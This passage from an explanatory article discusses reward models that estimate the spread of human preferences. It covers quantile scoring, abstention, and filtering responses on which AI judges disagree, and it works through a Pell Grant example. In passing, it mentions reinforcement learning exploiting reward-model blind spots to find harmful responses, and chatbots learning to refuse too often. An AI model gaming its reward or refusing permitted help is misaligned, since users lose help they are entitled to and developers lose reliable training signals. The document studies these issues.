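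These results come from using reward models to rank existing responses. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the 1% quantile, which could produce different results. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, so it might find harmful responses whose spread the reward model underestimates, or the chatbot might learn to refuse too often.

### Picking the best of several responses

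Fang and colleagues also tried different quantiles of their model, with two quality bars, in the best-of-N selection test described earlier. In that test, a reward model picks the best of up to 64 responses and UltraRM-13B judges the choice. Lower quantiles led to better choices.

This probably happened because lower quantiles reduce the effect of errors in the scores. When a model picks the highest of 64 estimates, it tends to pick one that is too high by luck. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across responses. One response has an estimated score of 3 with an error variance of 3, and another has a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected true qualities are 3 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.75 and 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, so the second response is the better choice even for someone who cares only about average quality.

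That is an argument for penalising uncertainty from a lack of data. It doesn't apply to disagreement, because the mean is not in doubt if the model accurately predicts that 20% of people love a response and 80% mildly dislike it. The experiment also can't show whether low quantiles harm minorities, because UltraRM gives each response one score, whoever the user is.

Wang and colleagues tried a milder penalty with their diffusion model, ranking responses by μ − 0.4σ, which is the 34% quantile of a normal distribution. Accuracy improved in all nine of their best-of-N tests, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points, or at most about one more correct choice in every 263 prompts. Several of the tests use the same prompts with different numbers of responses, so the nine gains are weaker evidence than nine independent gains would be.

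### Leaving uncertain cases out

Wang and colleagues got larger gains by letting the diffusion model decline to choose. For a pair of responses, they drew scores from both distributions, estimated the probability p that one response scores higher than the other, and calculated

U = 1 − |2p − 1|

The uncertainty U is 1 if each response is equally likely to score higher, and 0.2 if the probability p that one of them scores higher is 90%. For more than two responses, the researchers used the probability that the runner-up scores higher than the winner. They then discarded the 30% of decisions with the highest uncertainty.

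Accuracy on the remaining decisions rose by 1.0 to 6.2 points on the five PPE tasks with checkable answers and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB. On the RMB helpfulness pairs, it rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. This implies that the model judged about 64% of the discarded pairs correctly, so those pairs were harder than the ones it kept.

But U, like the overlap measure described earlier, is also high when the means are close. A Bradley-Terry model can also abstain when two scores are close. Wang and colleagues didn't test that alternative, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the spread. Someone also has to handle the decisions the system avoids. If a pair was hard because people disagree, sending it to another annotator would only add another opinion.

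In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea during training, but measured disagreement between two language models acting as judges instead of the spread from one reward model. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and scientific questions. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and the two judges rated them against a list of criteria. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for its group of eight and less likely if below.

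When the two judges' ratings of a response differed by more than a set fraction of the scale, the researchers replaced its reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. With a threshold of 0.3 on a five-point scale, this happened whenever the ratings were more than 1.2 points apart. The disputed response then had no direct effect on training, whereas risk-averse scoring would have made it less likely.

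| Judges and test | Without the filter | With the filter | Better of the two judges alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, HealthBench | 0.307 | 0.347 | 0.338 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, HealthBench | 0.330 | 0.364 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, GPQA Diamond | 0.372 | 0.412 | 0.400 |

HealthBench tests medical answers and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science. In the second and third rows, the researchers also gave more weight to the judge that was more certain of its rating. With the filter but without that weighting, the same pair of judges scored 0.295 on HealthBench, well below either judge alone. On GPQA Diamond, the best of the five judges tested alone scored 0.406, and the filtered pair's advantage over it was not statistically significant.

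The results also depend heavily on the threshold. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the first pair of judges scored 0.314 without a filter. With the filter, they scored 0.251 at a threshold of 0.15, 0.301 at 0.25, 0.330 at 0.30 and 0.273 at 0.35. The judges in this test gave whole-number ratings, so thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 should drop the same responses (those whose ratings differ by at least 2 points on a five-point scale, or 3 on a ten-point scale). The difference between 0.301 and 0.330 is therefore probably random variation between training runs, and it's nearly as large as the gains in the table. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could discard cases in which one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the other misses.

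Developers can also leave divisive prompts out of a benchmark, which was the purpose of the WildBench audit described earlier. In that audit, the benchmark's judge always preferred complying to refusing. Zhang and colleagues found that it also tended to rate requests for clarification lower than other responses. For six of the underspecified prompts, one of the responses asked the user what they meant, and that response lost five times.

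The problem also occurs outside WildBench. When Zhang and colleagues ran another popular judging prompt on MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 76% of the pairs that strongly divided annotators, 73% of the pairs on which they agreed and 43% of the pairs that most of them called a tie. A language model that follows a consistent policy, such as refusing whenever some people consider an answer unsafe, therefore loses points on questions with no agreed answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors examine such questions and remove them from tests of general ability. The developer would then need a separate test of how the model handles disputed requests, where its policy matters most.

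### What happens to the Pell Grant response

Risk-averse scoring does badly in the example that motivated DPL. In the illustrative numbers used earlier, information about the grant is worth −1 to each of the 80% of users from high-income families and 10 to each of the others, while the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The grant information has a mean value of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation has a 1% quantile of about −9, so the rule rejects the grant information, although no user loses more than 1.

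The spread is wide because some users benefit so much, and the rule penalises that benefit. If the information is worth G to low-income students, its mean is 0.2G − 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.4(G + 1). The 1% quantile of the normal distribution then falls by 0.73 for each unit increase in G, so the information scores lower the more these students need it. If the rule instead subtracts 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, the score rises with G, but the information scores higher than the alternative only if G is above 24, compared with 4 when the score is the mean alone.

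A model with the correct two-peaked distribution would avoid the perverse effect but still reject the information, because the 1% quantile would be −1. This would happen even if 95% of users needed the grant, since at this quantile a mild dislike shared by more than 1% of users outweighs any benefit to the rest.

The same rule can protect a different minority. In an earlier example, 90% of annotators slightly preferred a response that the other 10% found offensive and valued at −10. Scoring responses by a low quantile or by expected utility rejects that response, while the Borda count favours it. Risk aversion thus helps people who would be hurt by what a chatbot says, but it tends to fail those harmed by omissions.

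Whether an omission counts as a harm depends on the zero point of each person's scale, which votes don't reveal. Subtracting 10 from every utility of the low-income users leaves all their choices the same but reverses the risk-averse ranking:

| | Low-income users (20%) | High-income users (80%) | Mean | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale: grant information | 10 | −1 | 1.2 | −1 |
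| Original scale: alternative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted scale: grant information | 0 | −1 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Shifted scale: alternative | −10 | 0 | −2 | −10 |

On the shifted scale, a student who never hears about the grant is badly off, so the alternative is the risky response. The grant information's mean is 1.2 higher than the alternative's on both scales, but its 1% quantile is higher only on the shifted scale. To use a low quantile fairly, a developer has to compare how well off different people are, not just how much each gains or loses. Comparisons between responses can't show who is better off, however many the developer collects.

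Singha proposes a related method that gives less weight to rewards on which annotators disagree. It assumes that the reward is more likely to be wrong where disagreement is greater. In a simulated grid world, the method reduced visits to "trap" states, which have a high apparent reward but a low true one, by 93.6%. The simulated annotators disagreed about the traps by design, so the assumption was true there. In the Pell Grant example, the assumption is false because the users disagree even though each is right about what they need.

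### Choosing what to do with a divisive response

Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that, before deployment, developers read the responses with a wide spread and find out why people disagree. A developer can then choose among at least four policies.

Ranking by the mean is the natural choice if the developer wants the greatest total benefit and everyone must get the same answer. It counts a minority's gains as well as its losses, so the system would show the grant information. But it needs a believable estimate of how much people gain and lose, which usually means collecting ratings as well as votes. It also lets a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

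**Asking the user** can reveal the hidden context. If a chatbot asks whether a student needs financial aid and shows the grant information only to those who say yes, the average utility is 0.2 × 10 = 2, minus any utility lost by asking. This is better than showing the information to everyone if asking lowers utility by less than 0.8 per user on average. It won't work if users don't know the answer or have a reason to lie, as people who attempt jailbreaks do. Training on a language-model judge's scores may also teach a chatbot not to ask. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a set of underspecified prompts, a judge gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 to responses that asked for clarification and 8.5 to responses that covered several interpretations. Covering several interpretations is a good compromise when a brief mention is enough, since one sentence about the grant would inconvenience high-income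 students very little.

Personalisation methods such as VPL avoid repeated questions by inferring what a user wants from earlier answers. If the system misclassifies a share e of each income group, the average utility is 2 − 2.8e, which is higher than showing the information to everyone if e is below 29%. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because a system that assumes every user is from a high-income family is right 80% of the time but never mentions the grant. Developers should therefore measure errors separately for the minority. They also need to decide whether users would accept a chatbot that guesses their family's income.

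Using a low quantile is most justified when a bad response could seriously harm someone other than the user. Asking users what they want or personalising responses doesn't help in these cases, because a user's sincere wish for a dangerous answer doesn't justify providing it. Using the mean score may not help either, because the potential victims are usually not among the annotators. The developer should still check that the wide spread comes from an objection to harm. If the developer already knows which harms to prevent, a written safety rule might be more reliable.
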